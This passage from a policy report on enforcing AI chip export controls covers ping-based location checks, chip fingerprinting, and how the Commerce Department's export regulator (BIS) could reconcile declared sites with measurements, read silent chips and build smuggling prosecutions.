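The test was also easier than a registry's job in one respect, because the program looked for the closest match among 24 chips and the right chip was always among them. A registry would also have to recognise when it had never seen a chip, so it would need to decide how close a match has to be. But a transfer report already names the chip, so the registry could compare the new fingerprint with one stored record instead of searching them all.

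Tee and Happel have not yet shown that fingerprints stay stable after a chip has travelled, restarted or run at a different temperature. This is a serious gap for transfer reports, because the maker would take the first fingerprint at the factory and the registry would compare it with one taken at a data centre thousands of kilometres away. Nor have they shown that an attacker couldn't predict a fingerprint by simulating the chip. They suggest developing many different fingerprinting programs, so that an attacker who had beaten the known ones might still face a new one.

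Fingerprints are also hard to use in location checks because each run takes about 2.9 seconds, while a ping takes milliseconds. If an owner made the program run 1% faster, the reply would arrive 29 milliseconds early. At fibre speed, that would hide a move of 2,900 km, more than the distance from Singapore to Shenzhen. Confirming which chip a buyer has received doesn't require such precise timing, so fingerprints may be useful for transfer reports first.

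They would also be much cheaper to prepare for that purpose. With eight stored runs for each seed, as in the experiment, enough seeds for daily checks over five years would take almost 12 hours to record for each chip, but enough for ten sales would take about four minutes:

1,825 × 8 × 2.9 seconds ≈ 42,300 seconds

10 × 8 × 2.9 seconds ≈ 230 seconds

Chips already in customers' hands have no fingerprint taken at the factory. The registry could take one when the owner enrolled them, but it would have to trust that the owner had connected the right chip. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) describes a related method that identifies a GPU by the timing of its memory system, without a manufacturer's key or special hardware. Its example is a consumer Blackwell graphics card, which a registry might otherwise have to identify by its sticker.

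## Comparing declared sites with measured locations

Once a registry lists chips by public key, BIS can compare the site the owner declared for each chip with the chip's measured location. Reconciliation means making this comparison for every chip and finding the reason for each mismatch.

US filings don't yet give BIS enough information to make this comparison. Avellar points out that licence applications and export filings show what a buyer has received over time, not what is in the building today, and that general recordkeeping rules don't require inventory logs. BIS does require these logs and twice-yearly reports from Data Center Validated End Users, which are operators it has approved in advance. The procedure below assumes a registry with a current entry for every chip.

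### The procedure

1. Freeze both records at the same moment, such as midnight on 30 June. Wait for the reporting deadline to pass, so that late reports of sales made before the freeze can come in. For locations, use each chip's fastest replies from the week before.
2. Match the two lists by device identity key, and set aside any key that appears on only one of them.
3. For each matched chip, test whether the declared site lies within the distance that every landmark measured. Then test whether any forbidden place does too.
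4. Sort the chips by result.
5. Resolve the mismatches, starting with the cheapest checks. Correct the registry where someone made a mistake, and open an investigation where nobody can explain the difference.

The common date prevents false mismatches. If the ownership list dates from May and the pings from July, every chip that an honest company sold in June will seem to be in the wrong place.

The third step needs care because only a fast reply can disprove a declaration. If a chip declared in Johor answers a landmark in Tokyo within 4 milliseconds, it is less than 600 km from Tokyo and the declaration is wrong. A careful smuggler would delay the chip's replies to every landmark far from the declared site, so the replies may never contradict the declaration. But its replies to landmarks near the declared site will be too slow to confirm that it is there. BIS therefore has to follow up on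 slow replies as well as those too fast for the declared site.

Brass and Aarne's *Location Verification for AI Chips* works through an example with real network measurements. A Japanese company declares a chip in Tokyo, and the nearest landmark is in Osaka. A one-way trip between the two cities takes 4.665 milliseconds, which at fibre speed puts the chip within 933 km of Osaka and rules out China. If the company secretly resells the chip to a buyer in Shanghai, the trip takes 24.24 milliseconds. The limit then grows to 4,848 km, which no longer rules out China.

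The honest chip passes only because the test uses fibre speed. At the speed of light in a vacuum, the Tokyo measurement gives a much looser limit:

4.665 × 300 ≈ 1,400 km

Shanghai is about 1,360 km from Osaka, so the strictest test could not clear a chip that had never left Tokyo. Brass and Aarne expected this limit to fail nearby chips often, perhaps more than half the time. A landmark in Tokyo would solve the problem here, but each such fix adds a server to the network.

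### What each result can mean

| Result | Innocent explanation | Guilty explanation | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement | The chip is where the owner said | The chip is at another site nearby, or someone has copied its key | Inspect a few sites at random |
| Declared but never heard from | The chip is still in its crate, or a firewall blocks the challenge | Someone diverted the chip before installation | Ask for delivery records, then ask to see the chip |
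| Heard from but never declared | A report is late, or the chip is a warranty replacement | The owner bought it secretly | Ask the maker who first bought it and follow the sales forward |
| Heard from at an impossible distance | The owner moved it and forgot to report the move | The owner diverted it | Repeat the test with other landmarks, then question the owner |
| Too slow to confirm the site | The network is congested or takes a detour | The chip is far away | Trace the route and compare the chip with its neighbours |
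| One identity in two places | A landmark has a faulty clock or log | Someone has copied the key | Challenge both at once and suspend the key |
| Right place, but under another company's account | A tenant or contractor enrolled it | The owner sold or leased it without a report | Compare contracts and payments |

BIS should check that the landmarks are reliable before it accuses anyone on the basis of an impossible distance. Brass and Aarne cite research in which an attacker who manipulated a third of the landmarks shifted a computer's apparent position by about 700 km. BIS can repeat the calculation, leaving out one landmark at a time. If the contradiction disappears when a particular landmark is left out, BIS should check that server first.

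Finding one identity in two places is rarer and more alarming. Suppose a landmark in Johor and, a minute later, one in Tokyo each receive a response using the same key within 1 millisecond. Relays only add delay, so two machines must hold that key unless one of the landmarks is faulty. Tee and Happel's proposed fingerprints could help identify the original machine if the method proves reliable outside small tests.

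A mismatch between company names is usually weak evidence of a sale. NVIDIA offers Fleet Intelligence to owners, operators and cloud tenants, so three companies could each have a legitimate reason to enrol the same chip. But a mismatch may be the only sign of a sale if the chips stay in their racks.

### 2,000 chips in Johor

Suppose a Malaysian company has a licence for 2,000 chips, in 250 servers, and declares that they are at a data centre in Johor. The nearest landmark is a few kilometres away, and a chip in the building usually replies to it in about 1 millisecond.

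If the company moved some of the chips to Shenzhen, about 2,600 km away, each signal would have to cover that distance in both directions:

2 × 2,600 ÷ 200 = 26 milliseconds

The move would therefore add at least 26 milliseconds to a reply that normally takes one millisecond, which is more than any reasonable tolerance would allow. The real increase would probably be larger, because cables bend and traffic passes through equipment. In the Osaka example, the round trip to Shanghai took about 48 milliseconds, though a straight fibre would have needed only 14.

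Singapore is 20 to 30 km from the data centre, across a narrow strait. For a move of 25 km, the sum is:

2 × 25 ÷ 200 = 0.25 milliseconds

A busy router or a chip that took slightly longer to sign could add that much delay. CSET put the best precision of timing checks at about 32 km, and CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, written to defend the bill, gives a figure of about 50 miles (80 km). If the landmark were in Singapore, the chips would respond slightly faster after the move, but the change would be just as small. A shift of a quarter of a millisecond in 80 chips on the same night, with no change in the other 1,920, would be worth asking about, but it would be weak evidence.

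The short move could still be illegal. Taking the chips across the strait is a reexport to a country on the November rule's list, so this company would need a new licence.

Now suppose BIS freezes the records and gets these results:

| Result | Chips | Servers |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement | 1,904 | 238 |
| Declared but never heard from | 48 | 6 |
| Too slow to confirm the site | 32 | 4 |
| Right place, but under another company's account | 16 | 2 |
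| Total declared | 2,000 | 250 |
| Heard from but never declared | 8 | 1 |

The eight undeclared chips are replacements for eight of the silent ones. One server arrived with a faulty board, and the server maker replaced all eight modules before anyone switched it on. Neither company reported the exchange. BIS can confirm this from the repair order and correct both sets of entries.

The buyer says the other 40 silent chips are in crates because the building is waiting for a larger power supply. Avellar describes a way to test such a claim without sending an inspector. BIS would pick a few serial numbers at random and give the owner 24 to 48 hours to ship those chips to a US embassy, consulate or commercial office. If half the 40 chips had gone, there would be only about a 2% chance that five picked at random were all still in Johor. CSET rejected ordinary mail-in checks as insecure. The short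 deadline makes cheating harder, but a well-organised smuggler could still meet it, since a flight from Shenzhen takes only about four hours.

The 16 chips under another name are in a cloud customer's Fleet Intelligence account. A rental contract with matching payments would settle who owns them. The contract could also raise the separate question of whether the customer is Chinese.

That leaves 32 chips, in four servers, whose fastest reply all week was 31 milliseconds. At fibre speed they could be up to 3,100 km away, a range that includes Shenzhen but also Jakarta and Manila. Their declared neighbours reply in 1 millisecond, and the internet provider knows of no separate route for the four servers. BIS could give the buyer an hour to plug them into the same network switch as the neighbours. The next reply should be fast if the servers are in the building, but nobody could bring them back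 from Shenzhen in time, so a failed test would justify a visit.

### What agreement proves, and when to send an inspector

For each of the 1,904 chips whose declared and measured locations agree, BIS knows that a machine holding the right key answered from near the landmark and that the registered owner had declared a site in that area. A 1-millisecond reply rules out Shenzhen by a wide margin. The chip could still be in Singapore or in another company's building nearby, and the match doesn't show who rents it.

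An inspector has to visit when a border or another possible site lies within the method's margin of error and the law treats the two places differently. Visits are also necessary when chips that haven't responded pass their installation deadline, when replies are still slow after the network has been checked, and when the same key appears in two places. BIS should also visit a few randomly chosen sites where the declared and measured locations agree, because otherwise an owner who had found a way to fake the pings would never be inspected.

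Comparing stickers with a list is not enough during the visit. In the Super Micro case, prosecutors allege that the defendants relabelled dummy servers and that one of them posed as an assistant from the facility's law firm. Avellar recommends checking the representatives' credentials against names submitted in advance, making sure the equipment works, and using a powered-on chip's signature to confirm its serial number. In Johor, the inspector could also disconnect one rack at a time from the rest of the network and challenge its chips from a laptop. Any chip that answered would have to be in that rack, and therefore in Johor rather than Singapore.

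### Tolerances and workload

The number of cases that reach BIS depends largely on how long buyers are given to install new chips, how often landmarks challenge the chips, and how large a mismatch between the declared and measured locations has to be before someone asks about it.

The installation period has to allow for shipping, building work and shortages of electricity. Suppose a fleet of 100,000 chips takes in 20,000 new or resold ones a year, and installation takes 30 days on average:

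20,000 × 30 ÷ 365 ≈ 1,640 chips

On a typical day, about 1,640 chips would be silent for a good reason. A two-week limit would trigger queries about many of them. A 90-day limit would avoid most of those queries but give a smuggler three months to sell the chips and close the company. A better rule would let the buyer declare an installation date and let BIS ask to see the crates at any time before then. BIS could set shorter limits for new companies with no record of running data centres.

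More frequent checks shorten the time a diverted chip can go unnoticed, but they also produce more false alarms. The 1,000 false alarms a day that a 1% failure rate produces across 100,000 chips would swamp a small office. If an officer needs half an hour to look into each one, BIS needs more than 60 people doing nothing else:

1,000 × 0.5 ÷ 8 ≈ 63 officers

Waiting for three failures in a row brings the alarms down to one every ten days only if the failures are independent. Suppose instead that nine-tenths of the failures come from momentary congestion, which is independent from one day to the next, and one-tenth come from bad routes that last for weeks. The chance that an honest chip fails three times is then:

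0.009³ + 0.001 ≈ 0.001

Across the fleet, that leaves about 100 chips under suspicion. This is a tenth as many as after a single check, but a thousand times as many as would be expected if the checks were independent. Repeating the check more times would hardly reduce the number.

Counting alarms by site would reduce this work. If those 100 chips share one or two buildings, an officer can check them with one or two phone calls to an internet provider. The landmark can also ping an ordinary machine that the provider runs in the same building. If that machine slows down too, the network is the likely cause. If only the AI chips slow down, the alarm deserves more attention. The later plan for *Location Verification for AI Chips* suggests that landmarks automatically retest a chip when the delay exceeds a set maximum, which would clear many of the alarms caused by momentary congestion before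 an officer saw them.

With a three-failure rule, checking more often leads to a faster decision, in three days with daily checks compared with three months with monthly ones. But BIS shouldn't run all three checks in the same busy hour, because network congestion could then make them all fail.

Small mismatches are normal. Avellar cites a study of 1,056 Nvidia GPUs at an American supercomputing centre, where staff replaced about 0.45% of them a year. BIS might therefore decide to ignore a site that is missing fewer than 1% of its chips. In Johor that limit would be 20 chips, worth $800,000 at $40,000 each, and a company with 50 similar sites could lose nearly 1,000 chips without being queried. BIS could detect most such losses by adding up each owner's missing chips across sites and years. It could also query a few small mismatches at random, so that no owner could be sure of avoiding a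 query by staying below the limit.

The distance test can use a wide tolerance where the nearest forbidden place is as far away as Shenzhen. A 20 km tolerance, meant to catch moves from Johor to Singapore, would wrongly flag chips across Johor that are still at their declared sites, because the method is rarely that precise.

### Who compares the records

BIS holds the export filings, while chipmakers and data centre operators hold most of the location data. Someone has to combine the two, and each party that could do this raises a different problem of secrecy or trust.

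Nvidia is the easiest choice technically. It issues the keys and already collects data from its customers' servers, and Avellar reports that Nvidia has confirmed it is developing location checks based on reply times to its own servers. But to do the matching, Nvidia would need to see filings that the US government keeps confidential partly for commercial reasons, and AMD would not want a competitor reading a list of its customers. Trust is a bigger problem, because every mismatch Nvidia reports could lose it a buyer, and it has already undercounted Megaspeed's chips. IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (2026) reports that the company is looking for an outside chief compliance officer who will report to both Jensen Huang and the board. That may help, but BIS would still have to take the results largely on faith.

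If BIS did the matching itself, it could look for patterns that no single company would see, such as five buyers who each lost a few servers from the same reseller. Representative Bill Huizenga's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), a version of the Chip Security Act offered for the House defence bill, would give Commerce the power to do this. Commerce could keep a record of exported chips and require anyone from the designer to the distributor to supply the information for it. The drawback is that the US government would hold a database of foreign companies' computing power, and those companies and their governments may refuse to supply data for it. Some countries also have data localisation laws, which require companies to keep certain data within the country. The amendment would require Commerce to explain how its rules can work in those countries, but it doesn't specify a solution.

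A third party could hold the location data and report only mismatches to BIS. Avellar discusses independent auditors accredited by BIS, though no accreditation system exists yet. An auditor based in Malaysia could compare the records there and send only the mismatches abroad, which may satisfy a localisation law. Owners would also reveal less to the US government. But BIS would have to trust the auditor to report everything it should, and an auditor that depends on data centres for its fees has a reason to accept weak excuses.

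The definition of an exception then strongly affects which chips are reported to the government. The broad notification rule that Huizenga's version would allow could cover 72 chips in Johor: the 40 in crates and the 32 with slow replies. The CAIS Action Fund wants companies to keep the data and notify the government only when they have credible evidence of diversion or tampering, which might cover the 32. Elsewhere, the same document says companies would notify the government only after "confirming a diversion", and by that standard BIS would not be notified until somebody had visited the building. The narrowest definition would protect privacy better, but it would let the companies under suspicion decide whether to investigate.

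An independent auditor is probably the best of these choices if BIS appoints it and can check its work. The auditor needs each chip's key and declared site to do most of the matching, but not the price or the buyer's name, so the registry could replace company names with code numbers. BIS would look up the names only for exceptions. BIS could also repeat the whole comparison for a few sites each year, and test the auditor by declaring some of BIS's own chips at the wrong address. If the auditor failed to report those chips, BIS would have little reason to trust that sites with no reported problems were accurately declared.

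## What it means when a chip stops answering

If a chip smuggled to Shenzhen answers a location challenge, the delay in its reply shows that it may be far from its reported location. A smuggler can avoid this by keeping the chip from answering. The chip can still be used to train models, because training requires fast connections between chips but no connection to a landmark server. Blocking the pings takes no technical skill, since company firewalls normally do it anyway.

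Chips with honest owners also stop answering. A chip may have burned out, or its server may be waiting for a part. The owner may have stored it, retired it, or, for security reasons, installed it on a network with no outside connection. A landmark server can't distinguish any of these cases from a chip behind a firewall in Shenzhen. Silence is therefore likely to be the most common warning a registry produces, and BIS can interpret it only if it knows how often chips with honest owners stop answering.

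### Interruptions and permanent losses

The best-known failure figures come from Meta's 2024 report on training its Llama 3 model. As *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) recounts, Meta had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days on a cluster of up to 16,384 H100s. With eight chips to a server, that is about 3.8 interruptions a day for every 1,000 servers:

419 ÷ 54 ÷ 2.048 ≈ 3.8

A later Meta paper, *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026), reports a lower rate of 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers a day in a recurring job on about 32,000 GPUs. Hardware caused 78% of them. GPU memory was the largest single cause, at 22.9%, while faults in the GPU's computing units accounted for 7.4%. At Meta's overall rate, a fleet of 10,000 chips in 1,250 servers would have about 260 interruptions a quarter.

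An interrupted training job does not necessarily mean that a chip has been lost. Thousands of GPUs work in step on a job, so one fault can stop all of them, and many faults clear after a restart. *Leto* (Kim, Kim and Kim, 2026) cites two very different figures for the share of failures fixed by restarting on the same hardware: 22.7% across 19 large jobs at the Chinese company ByteDance, and 73% in a study of 256 GPUs.

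Chips that serve finished models to users also recover quickly. Saereesitthipitak, Feigin and colleagues (2026), in *Fast Recovery for LLM Serving via Decoupled Device Memory Lifetime in Dynamo*, followed 918 Nvidia GPUs for 18 weeks and counted 5,762 restarts. The GPU appeared intact in 4,443 of these, and the other 1,319 were ambiguous. The logs showed only three episodes that required a GPU reset. The median recovery took 3.5 minutes, and the restarts took up 2,967 of roughly 2.8 million GPU-hours, or about 0.1%. Even if chips never answered during restarts, a landmark server that contacted one at a random moment would get no reply about one time in a thousand.

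Permanent losses are much rarer, and the evidence on them is thin. *DumpsterCluster* (Cao, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports on 128 second-hand Nvidia V100s, a chip from 2018, that were run for a year. Of 58 incidents, 50 needed only a reset. The other eight required new parts, of which five were CPUs, two were network cards and only one was a GPU. One failure among 128 chips is 0.8% a year, but with so small a sample, the true rate could be anything from almost zero to about 4%. The study of 1,056 GPUs that Avellar cites put replacements at about 0.45% a year. At these two rates, between 11 and 20 of every 10,000 chips would die each quarter.

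The failed processors and network cards also matter, because a GPU needs both to pass on its signature. One failed network card could prevent eight working chips from answering.

Servers waiting for repair probably account for much of the innocent silence. They are silent for longer than a three-minute restart but, unlike a dead chip, can return to service. *ReviveMoE* (2026) cites hardware failure rates of 2% to 5% a month at IBM, and many of those failures need repair by the vendor. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes how one operator of thousands of GPUs takes faulty servers out of service and tries a reboot, a power cycle or a return to the vendor. Each server must then pass a test lasting 2 to 2.5 hours before it goes back to work. Repairs can take far longer than the test. *From ASIC to Fleet* (2026) reports that one in ten repairs to network cards at a very large data-centre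 operator took more than 188 hours, or nearly eight days.

Failure rates also differ widely between sites. The *BlueLM-2.5-3B Technical Report* (2025) describes an operator that cut its daily hardware failure rate from 2% to 0.1% by fixing recurring faults. The operator also keeps machines with a history of failure out of its large training runs, even after repair. Meta credits part of its improvement to aggressively isolating malfunctioning GPUs. Careful operators may therefore have fewer interruptions but more chips on a shelf, where they can't answer a landmark.

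### 10,000 chips in one quarter

Suppose a registry covers 10,000 chips. During one quarter, smugglers divert 50 and keep them offline, and 2% of the other 9,950 go silent for innocent reasons. These figures are illustrative, since nobody has published either rate for a registered fleet.

The 2% figure is plausible if BIS counts only silences longer than about a week. IBM's failure rates are 6% to 15% a quarter. If one repair in ten takes more than eight days, as with the network cards, repairs alone would silence 0.6% to 1.5% of the fleet for more than eight days each quarter. Storage and building work would add to this.

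9,950 × 0.02 = 199 innocent silent chips

50 ÷ (50 + 199) ≈ 20%

So a silent chip has about a one-in-five chance of having been diverted. That is 40 times the chance for a random chip in the fleet, but an officer who accused every silent chip's owner would still be wrong about four times out of five. The estimate also depends heavily on how often undiverted chips go silent. If only 0.5% of them did, the chance would be 50%, and if 10% did, it would be 5%.

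Filed explanations can help separate innocent silences from diverted chips. An owner might report that a chip is being repaired, has burned out or has been sold. The plan in *Location Verification for AI Chips* requires owners to report resales and decommissioning so that nobody can divert a chip unnoticed while it is legitimately offline. Suppose owners explain 80% of the innocent silences, while smugglers, who are reluctant to sign reports, file explanations for only 10% of the diverted chips. The registry can then treat explained and unexplained chips differently.

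But once smugglers see that inspectors pursue chips that stop answering without an explanation, they can start filing false repair reports, perhaps for 90% of the chips they divert.

| Silent chips | Diverted | Innocent | Chance of diversion |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 50 | 199 | 20% |
| Unexplained, when smugglers rarely file | 45 | 40 | 53% |
| Explained, when smugglers rarely file | 5 | 159 | 3% |
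| Unexplained, when smugglers usually file | 5 | 40 | 11% |
| Explained, when smugglers usually file | 45 | 159 | 22% |

At first, the chance that a silent chip has been diverted rises to 53% if its owner files no explanation. Once smugglers start filing explanations too, a chip with an explanation is twice as likely to have been diverted as one without, because honest owners forget to file more often than smugglers do. An office that kept closing cases whenever it received an explanation would close 45 of the 50 real diversions.

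Ownership-transfer reports make a chip's silence more informative only if somebody checks the explanations given for it. Suppose 204 silent chips have reported explanations, and 45 of those chips were diverted. If the checks expose 80% of the false explanations and wrongly reject 5% of the true ones, the rejected group will contain 36 diverted chips and 8 others, so a chip in that group has an 82% chance of having been diverted. The accepted group will contain 9 diverted chips and 151 others, which makes the chance about 6%.

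If whole servers go silent together, the 204 explained chips are only about 26 servers, few enough for BIS to check every one. The percentages would also be averages over very different cases. For example, the 50 diverted chips might be six or seven servers that belonged to one company.

Planned retirement could change these figures. Cao and colleagues put the usual working life of a data-centre GPU at about three years. If owners spread retirements evenly, a twelfth of the fleet, or about 830 chips, would leave each quarter. That is four times as many as stop answering for innocent reasons in the example. Most of the retired chips would still work and many would go to new owners, so BIS would need the sale reports to keep them off its list of suspects. Owners may not put much effort into these reports, because old chips sell for so little. By March 2026, a V100 that had cost $10,000 sold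 for $60, and an A100 that had cost $12,000 sold for $1,900.

### A graded response

The Chip Security Act would allow a "reasonable time" for checks and repairs before a company had to notify BIS about a chip. A schedule like the following would define that phrase, though its dates are only suggestions.

| Days since the last reply | What the registry or BIS does | What closes the case |
|---|---|---|
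| 3 | The registry sends the owner an automatic query | The chip answers, or the owner gives a reason |
| 14 | The owner must supply a reason, with a repair order or similar document | The repair centre or buyer confirms the document |
| 45 | The owner must prove repair or destruction, or show where the chip is | The chip signs a challenge, or an auditor sees the dead module |
| 60 | BIS or an accredited auditor visits | The inspector finds the chip |
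| After a failed visit or a refusal | BIS counts the missing chips against future licences and opens an investigation | The owner accounts for the chips |

Waiting three days would filter out nearly all software crashes. Nine-tenths of the network-card repairs finished within eight days, well before the 14-day deadline. But a very large operator has spare parts and technicians on site, while the Nagoya animation studio might wait a month for a part from Taiwan. The owner should therefore only have to explain the silence by day 14, even if the chip is still not answering.

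A dead chip cannot produce a signature to confirm its identity, as a repaired chip can. A photograph of a burned module is weak evidence because it could be staged, and defendants in the Super Micro case allegedly filled a warehouse with replica servers. BIS could ask owners or repair centres to keep dead modules for, say, six months, and then examine a few at random. Storage would be easy, since only 11 to 20 of every 10,000 chips are expected to die each quarter. The low failure rate would also make false reports easier to detect. An owner of 2,000 chips who reported 60 burned-out modules in a quarter would be claiming at least 15 times the expected rate.

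BIS shouldn't reject an explanation just because the fault sounds unusual, since the most common faults can differ between groups of GPUs. Memory was the leading cause of Meta's interruptions. But *Story of Two GPUs* (2025), which covers 1,168 Nvidia GPUs over two and a half years, found that GPU memory went more than 30 times as long between errors as other GPU hardware.

Looking at silent chips in groups can reveal patterns that a single case wouldn't. Brass and Aarne's *Location Verification for AI Chips* predicts that regulators will prefer to monitor chips that share a buyer or a shipping company. Suppose one reseller has sold 500 chips, or about 62 servers. At a 2% rate, BIS would expect one or two silent servers a quarter. Chance alone would produce four or more about 4% of the time, so among 50 honest resellers of that size, BIS should expect to see this about twice a quarter. Four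 silent servers would still be a good reason to inspect that reseller's customers first.

Some researchers would build enforcement into the chip itself. Brass and Aarne discuss disabling a chip whose location nobody can verify or, more mildly, slowing its links to other chips until the owner resolves the problem. The later plan would allow this only after thorough testing of the location system. The main difficulty is that an order to slow down can't reach an offline chip, so the chip would have to slow down by default whenever it lacked a recent permission. In the example, this would affect four undiverted chips for every diverted one, though many of the undiverted chips would be broken or in storage anyway.

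The Chip Security Act would not require any of this. The CAIS Action Fund quotes a clause under which the Act cannot be read to require a mechanism that hinders a chip, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". The group calls the clause a prohibition, but as quoted, it only keeps the Act from requiring these mechanisms. A chipmaker could still add one voluntarily, and Congress could require one in another law.

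Denying future licences is the more practical penalty. Most buyers in Malaysia and the other four countries in the November rule now need a licence for advanced chips, so a company that wants to expand has to apply to BIS again. The penalty does little to a shell company that never meant to reapply. It is also weaker in Japan, where the Nagoya studio needs no licence to buy more chips, although BIS could still add a company to its Entity List for refusing to cooperate.

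### When a whole site goes silent

If all 2,000 chips in the Johor data centre stopped answering on the same night, BIS should treat this as one event with a shared cause, because hardware faults don't hit 250 servers at once. The cause could be a power cut, a broken cable or a new firewall rule, or the owner could have loaded the servers onto lorries.

BIS can narrow this down quickly by looking at who else has gone silent:

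- If other owners' chips in the same building have stopped too, the likely cause is the power supply or the internet provider.
- If the owner's sites in other countries went silent on the same night, head office has probably changed its security policy.
- If chips belonging to many owners across a region stop answering the same landmarks, the fault is probably in the landmarks. An attacker could cause this by flooding them with traffic, but the *Location Verification for AI Chips* plan notes that most such attacks last only hours.
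- If every data centre in a country stops, the government there may have told them to, and the matter becomes one for diplomats.

A single site that goes silent while nearby sites keep answering deserves an urgent response. At $40,000 each, the Johor chips are worth $80 million, and all of them could be out of the country before a 14-day deadline passed. BIS could call the owner and the building's landlord the same day, and send an inspector within two or three days if their accounts didn't match.

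Another test is the site's electricity use. At about 1.5 kilowatts a chip, the Johor cluster draws around 3 megawatts when busy. If the site's consumption has dropped by that much, the servers are off or gone. If it hasn't changed, the machines are probably still running behind a firewall. The landlord or power company holds the readings, so the owner can't easily alter them. A smuggler could hide a removal by running heaters that use the same power, but at 10 cents a kilowatt-hour this would cost about $7,200 a day.

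When the site comes back online, the registry should compare the keys that answer with the ones that answered before the outage. An owner could use a real or staged power cut to remove a few dozen servers and blame the outage for their silence. Some hardware fails when switched off and on again, so a handful of missing chips would be normal. If 160 of the 2,000 chips stayed silent, they should go through the ordinary schedule, but with the inspection first.

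### Whether silence should count against the owner

There is a good argument that a chip's silence should have consequences for its owner. Only the owner can open a firewall that blocks the location pings, produce a repair order or take an inspector to a chip stored in a crate. If silence had no consequences, blocking the pings would be the easiest way to defeat the system, and honest owners would bear the burden of a check that smugglers could avoid.

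On the other hand, most of the silent chips in the example stopped answering for innocent reasons. Owners with old equipment, poor internet connections or no repair staff would have more silent chips to explain, so a rule that presumed guilt would burden a small Thai company more than a large American cloud provider, even if both were equally honest.

When a chip stops answering, the fairest rule is probably for BIS to ask the owner why, and to penalise the owner only for failing to reply. A chip can burn out through no fault of the owner, but an owner who ignores two letters and turns away an inspector has chosen not to cooperate. BIS can reasonably refuse that owner a licence, because the refusal concerns future sales and doesn't require proof of a crime. Prosecutors would need much more than silence to convict anyone.

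### Sites that can never answer

Some data centres are air-gapped, meaning their machines are permanently kept off the internet. Defence contractors, banks and research laboratories may all have reasons to do this. Chips at an air-gapped site are silent whether or not anyone has diverted them, so their silence doesn't change the chance of diversion, which in the example stays at 50 in 10,000, or 0.5%.

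Owners of air-gapped sites need a different check. CAIS Action Fund's *Why America Needs the Chip Security Act* presents the bill's option of periodic on-site audits as the answer. An auditor can challenge the chips from a laptop, as in Johor, without any of the owner's data leaving the building.

Between visits, BIS would have no way to know that a chip had left. With two announced visits a year, an owner could sell chips in January and have until June to invent an explanation. Unannounced visits would give the owner less time to prepare, though a secure site may need a day's notice to clear an inspector.

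A sealed device inside the isolated network could fill part of the gap. It would challenge the chips every day, time their replies and store the results for the next auditor. The device would have to generate its own random numbers and detect tampering, because otherwise the owner could have the chips sign a year's worth of challenges in one afternoon. It would also need protection against being moved along with the chips. Having staff carry challenges in and signatures out by hand would be cheaper, but the delay would be hours instead of milliseconds, so the signatures would prove that somebody still had access to the chips without showing which country the chips were in.

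If owners could claim that a site was isolated after a query arrived, they would have an easy excuse for a chip that didn't answer. They should therefore register the site as isolated before installing the chips, give a reason and pay for the extra audits. The registry should still query those chips. A reply would mean that somebody had connected a supposedly isolated machine to the internet, perhaps after a sale.

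## Using both records to prove a smuggling case

BIS can refuse a licence to an owner who ignores its letters. But a prosecutor has to prove several facts beyond reasonable doubt to send that owner to prison, and neither location data nor transfer reports cover them all.

### What the law requires

The main US statute, the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, makes it a crime to break the export rules wilfully. For a smuggled chip, the prosecutor has to prove four elements:

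- The rules control this kind of chip.
- The defendant exported, reexported or transferred it, or attempted or conspired to do so.
- The transaction needed a licence and didn't have one.
- The defendant acted wilfully.

The maximum sentence is 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine for each violation. Wilfulness is usually the hardest element to prove. Courts generally take it to mean that the defendant knew the conduct was unlawful, though not necessarily which regulation it broke. A driver who thinks a crate holds ordinary servers for a Malaysian bank isn't acting wilfully. Defendants rarely confess, so juries infer knowledge from behaviour such as swapping labels or inventing a customer.

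BIS can also bring a civil case, which is much easier to win. For most violations, it doesn't have to show that the company knew it was breaking the rules, only that the violation more likely than not took place. The maximum penalty is the greater of $300,000, adjusted for inflation, or twice the value of the transaction. In February 2026, BIS announced a $252 million penalty against Applied Materials, an American maker of chipmaking equipment. According to Fortune (2026), the company had illegally shipped $126 million of equipment to China through a Korean subsidiary, so the penalty was twice the value of the goods. Such a penalty matters to a company with assets and a future in American trade, but a shell company can close instead of paying.

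Prosecutors often add a charge under the federal smuggling law, which carries up to 10 years in prison. That law covers goods leaving the United States, so it wouldn't apply to a chip that went from a Taiwanese factory to Malaysia and then to China.

### When the false report is the crime

Two other federal laws punish the lie itself, each with up to five years in prison. One covers anyone who knowingly files a false export declaration or knowingly fails to file a required one. The other covers anyone who knowingly and wilfully makes a material false statement to a federal agency. A statement is material if it could influence the agency's decision, even if the agency didn't believe it.

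A person can therefore commit an offence by submitting a false form, even if nobody ever finds the chips. Suppose the Nagoya animation studio sold its 64 chips to the broker in September 2029, and three months later certified to BIS that all 64 were still in its racks. The broker's payment and the empty racks would show that the statement was false. Prosecutors would still have to bring a Japanese executive before an American court.

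The wording of the form affects how easy the lie is to prove. An answer to "Are these chips at this address today?" is either true or false, while people can argue over whether someone broke a general promise to comply with the law. BIS could also print a warning above the signature that sending the chips to China without a licence is a crime. A signer would then find it harder to claim ignorance, which would help prosecutors prove wilfulness if they later brought an export charge.

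The table matches what a prosecutor has to prove with the two records.

| What the prosecutor must prove | Location data | Transfer report | Other evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rules control the chip | The chip's certificate identifies the model | Model and serial number | An engineer's testimony about its performance |
| The chip went somewhere forbidden | Strong, if a landmark near that place got a fast reply | Usually nothing, since smugglers report permitted sites | Customs records, photographs, seized hardware |
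| The defendant sold or moved it | Nothing | The last registered owner and the reported sales | Payments, waybills, messages |
| Nobody had a licence | Nothing | Any licence number the seller claimed | A search of BIS's files |
| The defendant knew it was unlawful | Nothing directly | A signed false answer or a signed warning | Messages, witnesses, odd prices |
| A statement to the government was false | A measurement that contradicts the declared site | The statement itself | Later sales records, empty racks |

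A slow reply to a landmark in Singapore is a reason to investigate, but to prove that a chip is in China, a prosecutor would want a fast reply to a landmark near the chip. Suppose one of the Nagoya chips answers a rented server in Hong Kong in 1 millisecond, which puts it within 150 km even at the speed of light in a vacuum. All the land within that distance is in Hong Kong, Macau or the Chinese province of Guangdong, and the US chip controls apply to all three. The prosecutor could therefore prove that the chip was somewhere the controls cover without knowing which building it was in. But a careful smuggler wouldn't let the chip answer at all, so many cases would still depend on paperwork and witnesses.

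### The Singapore server case

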